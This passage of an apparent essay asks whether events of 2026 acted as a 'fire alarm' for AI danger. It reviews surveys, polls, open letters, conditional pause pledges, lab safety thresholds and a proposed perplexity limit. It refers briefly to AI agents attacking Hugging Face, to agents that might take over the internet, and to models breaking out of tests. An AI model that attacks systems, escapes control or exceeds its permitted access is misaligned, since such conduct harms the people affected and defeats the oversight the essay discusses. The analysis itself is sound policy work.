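| 14-day wait before new Anthropic models help build others | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment |
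| Outside evaluators inside companies | At work in Anthropic; encouraged elsewhere by a voluntary accord |
| American law allowing the government to block unsafe training | Proposed |
| Pause in AI development and ban on superintelligence | Proposed by Sanders |
| Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Proposed by OpenAI's leaders |
| Agreement with China to slow down | None, though the two countries had arranged a hotline for AI incidents |

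Nobody had halted frontier AI, and the companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI had been preparing its Astra model when it published its August report. It released an improved version in November, and Anthropic and Google released new flagship models the same month.

Amodei called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic believes about the danger, not on what its rivals know or do. If the company kept it, at least one lab would stop without common knowledge. But it would do so when stopping alone seems worst to it, because less careful developers would carry on.

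The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is unimpressed by Anthropic's claim to lead by example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence and towards a safety standard he considers "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a six-week delay matters little compared with the effect of having a strong competitor in the race.

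### Three readings of the year

Some observers thought the alarm had rung. In August, Mowshowitz subtitled *AI #179 Part 2* "Hearing The Fire Alarm". The best evidence for this view is how abruptly powerful people changed what they said and did. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training, citing the incident as a reason. Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow the whole industry, and his main rivals agreed with him within a day. Contrary to Yudkowsky's prediction about panics, the worry of 2026 followed from what real systems had done, and much of it was about losing control of them.

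But if the attack was an alarm, it needed a good deal of explaining before the lab heads made their public call. People usually leave a building within minutes of hearing a bell, whereas the call came more than seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and four days after a resignation that disclosed no new incident.

That delay fits Grace's account of gradually building concern better. On 4 June, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic published a report warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. The attacks, the employees' letter, Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply followed, and only then Amodei's essay. Martin names the attack on Hugging Face as one cause of the September alarm, but he also describes a cumulative effect as more scientists gave warnings and more people saw for themselves what AI could do. Musk's endorsement suggests that his threshold for joining had been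 met. Anthropic's delay was not a response to any particular incident, which is what one would expect if concern can lead to action without an alarm.

Gradual concern is an easy explanation to fit after the fact, however, because almost any event has forerunners. The attack on Hugging Face also seems to have done more than add to a build-up of concern. Without it, Amodei would have lacked one of his two main reasons, and OpenAI would have had much less cause to stop training in August.

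Yudkowsky's defenders can say there was still no shared certainty. The president thought the concerns were exaggerated, his adviser suspected a scheme, and the chief executive of the company under attack wanted AI to be more widely available. Even the four lab heads agreed only on a slower pace, and Amodei still believed that companies could build AI safely. If the standard is that everyone must know and agree, Yudkowsky was right, but most disasters that led to new laws would not meet that standard either.

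His more specific predictions were less accurate. He expected people who had put off safety work to put it off again after each year's advances, yet two leading companies moved staff to it, and OpenAI cited the incident as a reason. He expected heads of major research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction, but in September the most prominent of them did the opposite, although a few months is too short to settle the matter. His expectation that nobody would agree in advance on what counts as an alarm has held up so far. The White House accord calls for evaluators but specifies no finding that would require a company to stop.

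Defenders can also reply that these agents were already so capable that any alarm in 2026 came at the last moment, as Yudkowsky predicted. Nobody can judge this until it is clear how far away AGI was. The reply would also change his claim from a prediction that no alarm will come to one that an alarm will come too late to be useful.

The gradual reading explains the restraint that did occur, but a lack of shared certainty about the danger does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a halt. Even company leaders who agreed that progress was too fast kept training models, because they doubted that others, especially in China, would stop, and no law required anyone to stop. Had they been more convinced of the danger, they still would not have known what their rivals would do.

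The time left for a law may be short. Amodei estimated in September that agents capable of taking over the internet might exist between March and September 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, which leaves two to eight months, and Trump would still have to sign any bill. Congress needed most of a year to pass a drug law after thalidomide was withdrawn, and Kefauver had begun his hearings two years before the withdrawal.

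## What people believe about AI danger and what they think others believe

An ordinary opinion poll of the four lab heads in September 2026 would have shown that they agreed AI was moving too fast, but not that they doubted others would stop.

### What a survey would have to ask

Polls usually record first-order beliefs, meaning what each person thinks. Common knowledge also depends on second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe, and on higher-order beliefs above those. Suppose 70 per cent of adults in each of two countries worry about AI. People in the first country guess that about 70 per cent of their fellow citizens are worried, while people in the second guess 30 per cent. A pollster who asks only whether people are worried will get the same result in both countries, although only the second has pluralistic ignorance.

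To tell the two apart, the pollster must also ask people what share of some named group is worried. The choice of group matters because a senator cares about voters at home and a researcher about colleagues. The perception gap is the difference between the true share and the average guess, which is 40 points in the second country. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a similar test on language-model agents. In each group, 80 per cent of the agents privately opposed a policy. After a group discussion, the researchers asked the dissenting agents what share of the others also opposed it. The average guess was 66, 49 or 42 per cent, depending on the model. This is poor evidence about people, but researchers could put the same question to a lab's staff or to members of a legislature.

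A survey could also ask people what they think others would guess about how many people are worried. Someone may know that most colleagues are worried and still believe that nobody else has noticed. Few people can follow such questions very far, so a survey can more easily show that common knowledge is missing than that it exists.

The most useful survey questions about a halt would be about what people would do. In the two-lab game, a lab needed to be 60 per cent confident that its rival would pause. Pollsters could ask each lab's managers how likely their rival is to pause if they do, and ask researchers how many colleagues would have to sign a call for a halt before they would sign it themselves. To detect preference falsification, pollsters could compare anonymous answers with answers given under people's own names.

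### What AI researchers have answered since 2016

The longest-running series of expert surveys covers only what respondents themselves believe, not what they think others believe. Grace and colleagues began it in 2016 by surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 122 years. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first.

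| Year | Replies | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The last column comes from a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The two dates were still 69 years apart in 2023, and neither had moved nearly that much since 2016. If small changes in wording shift forecasts this much, many researchers probably have no settled forecast for their colleagues to know about.

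Researchers also disagree more widely than the median of 5 per cent suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes another question from the 2023 survey, about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share of researchers who put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent across the different wordings, so whether they were a majority depended on how the question was worded.

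Most of the researchers who received the 2023 survey did not answer it. If those who didn't answer all thought alike, the true share behind the 37.8 per cent could be anything from 6 to 91 per cent. They surely did not, but who answers can still matter a great deal. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers put a similar question to their audience, who had chosen to spend time on the subject, and the average answer was 50.5 per cent.

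*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey with a different sample, which collected 170 replies from four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Since "bad" covers much more than extinction, the later figure of 5 per cent for extinction does not mean that experts became less worried.

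*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a smaller survey of 111 AI experts. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. This may be because learning about them makes people worry, or because people who already worry read more about them.

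In all these surveys, researchers who could answer in private still disagreed about the danger, so an event that only revealed everyone's private views would not make them agree. But the answers predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### How worried the public is

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, 46 per cent in all. After the burst of warnings that followed ChatGPT, the total fell to 43 per cent in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to 36 per cent at the turn of November and December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It rose again between March and June 2025.

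The recovery was uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent among liberals, but had gone from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, who had lived through the same events.

YouGov's question is also ambiguous. People may say they are concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 voters about likelihood, and about a quarter thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Six per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

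Softer wording produces higher figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can accept that something could happen without expecting it to. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Another September poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

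Ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the worry. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

### Slowing down, stopping and trusting the companies

Several pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January, and YouGov (2026) asked the question in May. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

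| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Support for a halt is much lower. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. The largest group, 47 per cent, wanted them to slow down, while 30 per cent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

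Campaigners get larger majorities when they ask about systems that do not exist yet. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Neither position requires people to give up anything they already use. A time limit also seems to increase support. In 2023 YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 per cent among people given no arguments, 61 per cent among those given an argument in favour and 60 per cent among those given arguments on both sides.

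Few people trust the companies to manage the danger. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. British opinion is similar. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. Distrust weakens the companies' warnings as well as their reassurances, and the best-known warnings of September 2026 came from the heads of these companies.

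Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 48 per cent wanted much more regulation and another 27 per cent wanted somewhat more. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But most doubt that the government will do this well. Only 36 per cent told Fox News in January that they were confident it could regulate AI properly, and in a CBS News poll two-thirds thought that government policy would not make sure AI was used appropriately.

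### Before and after September 2026

Quinnipiac polled Americans about AI before and after the events of September. In March 2026, 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. The figure was little changed, at 53 per cent, in the poll released on 30 September. The increase had come before the attack on Hugging Face.

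This does not show that the public ignored the warnings, because the question was about daily life. Someone who has just begun to fear a takeover by AI agents may still find a chatbot useful at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that opinion has shifted more. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

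Two pollsters using different methods measured the share who think AI is moving too fast, at 71 per cent in May and 64 per cent in October, so the apparent fall does not show a trend either. A better test may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which asked Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. If it asks them again, it can measure what changed after the summer.

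### What people think others think

There is little direct evidence of what people think others believe about AI danger. The surveys described so far asked people for their own views, so they cannot show whether the public, researchers or legislators underestimate how many others are worried or would support a halt. The AP-NORC report includes one relevant interview, with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said that "people relate to that". He seems to have assumed that his fear was common, but one interview cannot show how many people assume the same.

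Climate change is the best-studied comparison. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported major climate policies, but people guessed on average that only 37 to 43 per cent did. In 2024 Peter Andre and colleagues reported a similar gap in a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income each month to fight global warming, but people guessed on average that 43 per cent would.

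Part of such a gap can come from people who don't know and guess a number near the middle. But if everyone either knew the answer or guessed 50, the average would fall between 50 and 69. The actual average was below 50, so many people must have believed that only a minority was willing to pay.

Politicians and their advisers make the same mistake. Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley surveyed ordinary people and elites in the United States and China, and found that every group underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. A study of senior US congressional staff also found that many misjudged what their constituents wanted, including on limits to carbon emissions. If congressional staff misjudge voters on AI in the same way, some legislators may be holding back from a policy their voters would welcome.

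The comparison with climate change has limits. Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, so they have a vivid idea of who the opponents are and may overestimate their number. Most have no such picture of people who are calm about AI. But they discuss AI's dangers less often, which could make the gap larger. And most Americans do not want a halt, so someone who guesses that only a minority supports one is right. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) suggests a cheap way to make a first estimate of what people think others believe about AI, but researchers would still have to check it against people's real answers.

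### Telling people the true figure

If hidden agreement holds people back, telling them about it should change what they do. Several experiments have tried this, with mixed results.

Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim studied American students who worried about climate change but thought others did not. These students were less willing to talk about it, mainly because they expected to seem less competent. This is close to the embarrassment Yudkowsky describes. Students became more willing to discuss climate change when the researchers told them that others shared their concern.

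In Mildenberger and Tingley's experiments, support for climate policies rose after people corrected their beliefs about others. Andre and colleagues asked Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who first learned how many of their fellow citizens were trying to fight global warming, or thought that people should, gave slightly more.

Correcting pluralistic ignorance looks less effective when the task is harder. A study of about 59,000 people in 63 countries compared eleven ways of promoting climate action, including this one. None of them got participants to do more of a dull on-screen task that they had to work through to plant trees.

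Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a larger change in behaviour in Saudi Arabia. Most young married men in their sample from Riyadh privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from 23 to 32 per cent. Each man could act on this information without waiting for anyone else or for a change in the law.

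News about other people can also have the opposite effect. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked students how many of their fellow students planned to go, then told some of them the true figure. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. As in the volunteer's dilemma, they apparently decided that the march did not need them. A poll showing wide support for a halt might therefore embolden a legislator who needs a majority, but persuade a voter that there is no need to write to a legislator.

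### Worry without a way to act

Most Americans readily tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and newspapers report these poll results. A public alarm would therefore add little to their knowledge that others are uneasy, although no one has measured exactly what they believe about other people's views.

Part of the explanation is that too few people are worried enough. Only 30 per cent of Americans chose the option of stopping, and hardly any voters rank AI among their most important issues. A halt, unlike a slowdown, may simply lack enough support. An event that persuaded people the danger was greater could raise that support without creating common knowledge.

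The polls on slowing AI fit much better with the explanation that people are openly worried but have no means of acting. Large majorities want slower development and binding safety standards, but they don't trust the companies or the government to deliver them. Theusch said of AI that he did not "have anything I can do to control it". Voting lets people choose between candidates, but it doesn't let them pause a lab or inspect one in China.

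Hidden worry is most likely to matter in small groups whose members watch one another closely, such as legislators and the staff of AI companies. More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter. Researchers would need a confidential survey inside the companies to find out how many others agreed with it but kept quiet, and how many colleagues those employees thought shared their view.

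## Attempts to create an alarm on purpose

Yudkowsky claims that no fire alarm for AI will come. Grace replies that AI seems to have no alarm because nobody has built one. With fire, someone designed a device that turns a little smoke into a very loud noise, and others taught the people in the building to leave when they hear it. She doubts that anyone would run outside so fast if the alarm were a natural object that happened to react to fire equally well.

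### What a built alarm needs

Grace advises people who want an alarm to choose a measurable sign before anyone has a reason to dispute it. She suggests getting respected authorities to agree on what the sign means and which precautions it calls for, then regularly publishing how far away it is. When the measure reaches the chosen level, an alert goes out for specific parties to take a specific step. Half-jokingly, she imagines sirens blaring from every building when somebody reaches GPT-7 and continuing until the authorities have checked that all is safe.

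She adds that the measure need not be accurate. Inaccuracy is acceptable in a dormitory fire alarm, because a false alarm only sends the residents outside for ten minutes. Stopping AI training for months by mistake could cost billions of dollars, so companies would want good evidence that the measure tracked danger before they agreed to be bound by it. Whether or not it is accurate, an alarm created on purpose works only if everyone concerned notices the signal and knows what it requires them to do.

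Several of Grace's other suggestions need no agreement between rivals. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who reviews the safety of its projects and has the authority to tell colleagues to stop work on one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives its staff on duty a little of this authority. Organisers of a large meeting could have people discuss a worry in pairs and then in small groups before anyone has to speak to the whole room. Grace imagines splitting an audience that ignores an alarm into a hundred rooms of five. Some groups would probably leave, and the others might see them go. People can also write down now what would make them act, so they notice later if their standards have slipped.

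Evidence that people can cite also helps, and Grace gives the example of surveys of machine-learning researchers. But a warden or a small discussion group can only change what happens inside one organisation, and a lab that worries about its rivals needs a signal that reaches them too.

### Four public statements

An open letter lets everyone see who else has signed. Campaigners and researchers have published four prominent ones about advanced AI. The last column of the table below lists what happened after each letter, though the letter did not necessarily cause it.

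| Date | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading lab announced a pause |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The Bletchley summit, five months later |
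| October 2025 | 50,000 people within weeks, including Hinton and Bengio | A ban on developing superintelligence | No ban, though Sanders promised a bill in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | Four lab heads backed a slower pace in September |

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter was the most specific about what people should do. Its signers called on all labs to pause immediately, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose the pause if the labs would not. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so the letter gave them no reason to expect one another to stop. Musk did sign, although he had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. Some early signatures were forged. In April Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, but he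 also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. An outsider could not have told whether a lab was pausing or merely between models.

In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, got the lab heads' signatures by asking for much less. Its statement was one 22-word sentence saying that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who agreed on little else could sign it. Everyone could now see that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were willing to say this publicly. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament. But the statement did not specify what anyone should do about the risk, and the labs kept training larger models.

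In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported 50,000 signers. This wording reverses the effect of expert disagreement, which is one of Yudkowsky's problems. If a halt begins only when experts agree that AI is dangerous, training continues for as long as they dispute the evidence. Under the proposed ban, the same dispute would keep training stopped.

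A ban of this kind doesn't depend on an alarm, but somebody would have to impose it, and the heads of the leading labs again did not sign. It is also unclear how anyone would know, before training a system, that it would count as superintelligent. A lab could have endorsed the ban in 2025 without changing its work.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The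 letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the day of publication.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

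These shares probably understate support among the people who matter most, since many employees do no research and a much larger share of the best-known people signed. Mowshowitz noticed that one leading developer, Musk's SpaceXAI, was missing. For a slowdown that needs every leading lab, that absence matters more than a few hundred extra signatures from other labs would.

The letter's signers publicly stated that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, which gives a lab more reason to expect its rivals to carry on. But they also implied that their companies might welcome a joint slowdown, as in an assurance game. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

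The signers did not promise to do anything themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later. Soares complained that readers could take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean fixing models that break out of tests, while signers could mean preventing machines from wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording as the way to get so many important people to sign. He is probably right, but when people sign the same statement for different reasons, they learn less about one another's views than they might assume from the number of signatures.

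### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge takes effect only once enough others have made it, which removes the risk of moving alone. Without such a pledge, four labs might each gain 10 if all four pause, while a lab that pauses without all the others loses 15. If each lab thinks each of its three rivals has an 80 per cent chance of pausing, independently of the others, it puts the chance that all three will pause at 0.8³, or 0.512. Pausing then has an expected value of 0.512 × 10 − 0.488 × 15 = −2.2, so every lab carries on.

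Now suppose each lab can sign a pledge to pause once all four have signed. If any lab refuses, the pledge never takes effect, so a lab loses nothing by signing even if it expects its rivals to refuse. If each lab thinks its rivals are as likely to sign as they were to pause, signing is worth 0.512 × 10, or 5.12. No lab has to go first, as someone did in Granovetter's crowd.

Conditional pledges solve the problem of who goes first, but the labs still need inspectors, because the pledges work only if the signers keep their word. When the pledge takes effect, a lab must still be 60 per cent confident that all the others will stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would do best to sign and then cheat.

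In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an ordinary one. To keep such a promise, managers have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals have met the condition, and companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence. Irving prefers that one lab pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. That lab can define the pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating a definition with everyone else.

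A lab in the two-lab game might risk little by running a trial of this kind. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and one lab pauses for a month to see whether its rival will join. The lab loses 15/12, or 1.25, during that month. If the rival joins for the other eleven months, the lab gains 10 × 11/12, or about 9.2. The trial is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 14 per cent chance of joining, compared with 60 per cent when the lab had to commit for the whole year. This calculation understates the chance needed if a month's absence is enough to lose customers for good.

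Lab heads have come close to making conditional pledges. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In June, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for leading labs in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company thinks one lab pausing alone would achieve much less. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

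None of these statements binds anyone to stop. Hassabis spoke of advocating a pause, and nobody has set up a register where companies could record their promises and see who else had signed. A condition that requires more labs to sign is also harder to meet. In the four-lab example, a signer's pledge had about an even chance of taking effect. With ten labs, the chance that the other nine sign falls to 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. A company that expects the condition never to be met can publicly support a pause without expecting to have to stop.

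Employees could make pledges without their companies. The forum proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that researchers pledge to leave work that advances AI for a set number of months once enough peers had agreed to do the same. A website would publish a running total for each company, without naming the company, so signers could see how close they were to the required number. Signers would risk their jobs, and foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas. The proposal's author asked for comments but could not lead the project. Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a smaller sacrifice on the website of their 2025 book, where readers could promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same promise.

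Governments made a conditional pledge in the Montreal Protocol, which could take effect only after enough countries had ratified it. No government is known to have made such a pledge about stopping AI.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes tying such promises to a test. Developers would check their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its maker and the other developers would pause related work until they met agreed safety standards. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. This version comes closest to a real fire alarm, because everyone hears the result from the same source and already knows what to do. Competition law could be an obstacle, as it was for the lab heads in September 2026.

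### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The labs have so far mostly written their own tests. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Such a threshold requires a developer to stop only until it has better safeguards, so it is compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement, noted by Fortune (2024) during the summit, that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable.

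Labs have since treated several models as having reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It tightened its security, added filters and released the model. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and released it with extra safeguards. Both companies acted without waiting for certainty, which Yudkowsky might not have expected, but the thresholds only required them to take precautions.

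Promises to stop have proved weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its binding commitment to pause training, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*. It adopted a framework it described as nonbinding and open to change. *Anthropic's Pause Proposal Questioned After February Policy Reversal and Trillion-Dollar IPO Plans* treats the reversal as a reason to distrust the company's June proposal for a collective pause. The reversal and the proposal are compatible, since a lab in an assurance game would refuse to stop alone but offer to stop with others. But rivals would have to rely on Anthropic's promise to stop, and it had withdrawn an earlier one in February.

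OpenAI promised that if a model reached "critical", its highest level of risk, the company would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have reached that level. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI's definition of critical hacking ability included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The agents had found an unknown flaw and broken into a real company, but people could still argue about how many systems counted as "many" and how well Hugging Face had defended itself. OpenAI stopped some of its training, but outsiders could not tell whether the threshold had required it to.

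A lab's safety policy works badly as an alarm if the lab itself decides whether the alarm has gone off and can change how it must respond. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that labs could share. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower values mean better prediction. Researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each word fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

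The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the loss values that Pachocki published, which OpenAI had measured on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments.

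Pachocki suggested that labs agree on limits and cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safeguards improved. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman thought every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment. OpenAI had paused training in September because of an incident, whereas a perplexity limit could stop a lab before an incident happened.

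In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Stephen Downes (2026) thought that evolving limits amounted to no limits at all. That seems too harsh, since engineers also raise the permitted load on a bridge after they strengthen it. The danger is that the company that wants to cross a limit may also decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check them.

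Perplexity has some advantages as a signal. A lab can measure it early, while the model is still on the lab's own computers, and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be. One reader quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it better than a limit on computing power, because labs keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computing. Pachocki also gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, since competitors could see more clearly where OpenAI stood.

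Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference in scores came from training after the stage that perplexity measures, mainly reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would push labs to do more of this later training, which Kaplan warned might be more dangerous.

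Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast AI would still improve under a limit on perplexity. He compared models that anyone can download and run, and whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capabilities still improved 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading labs' models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take about two years under a fixed limit (1.3 to 2.9 years across that range). Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially if labs could improve their models only at fixed perplexity. Such a limit might therefore slow progress without halting it.

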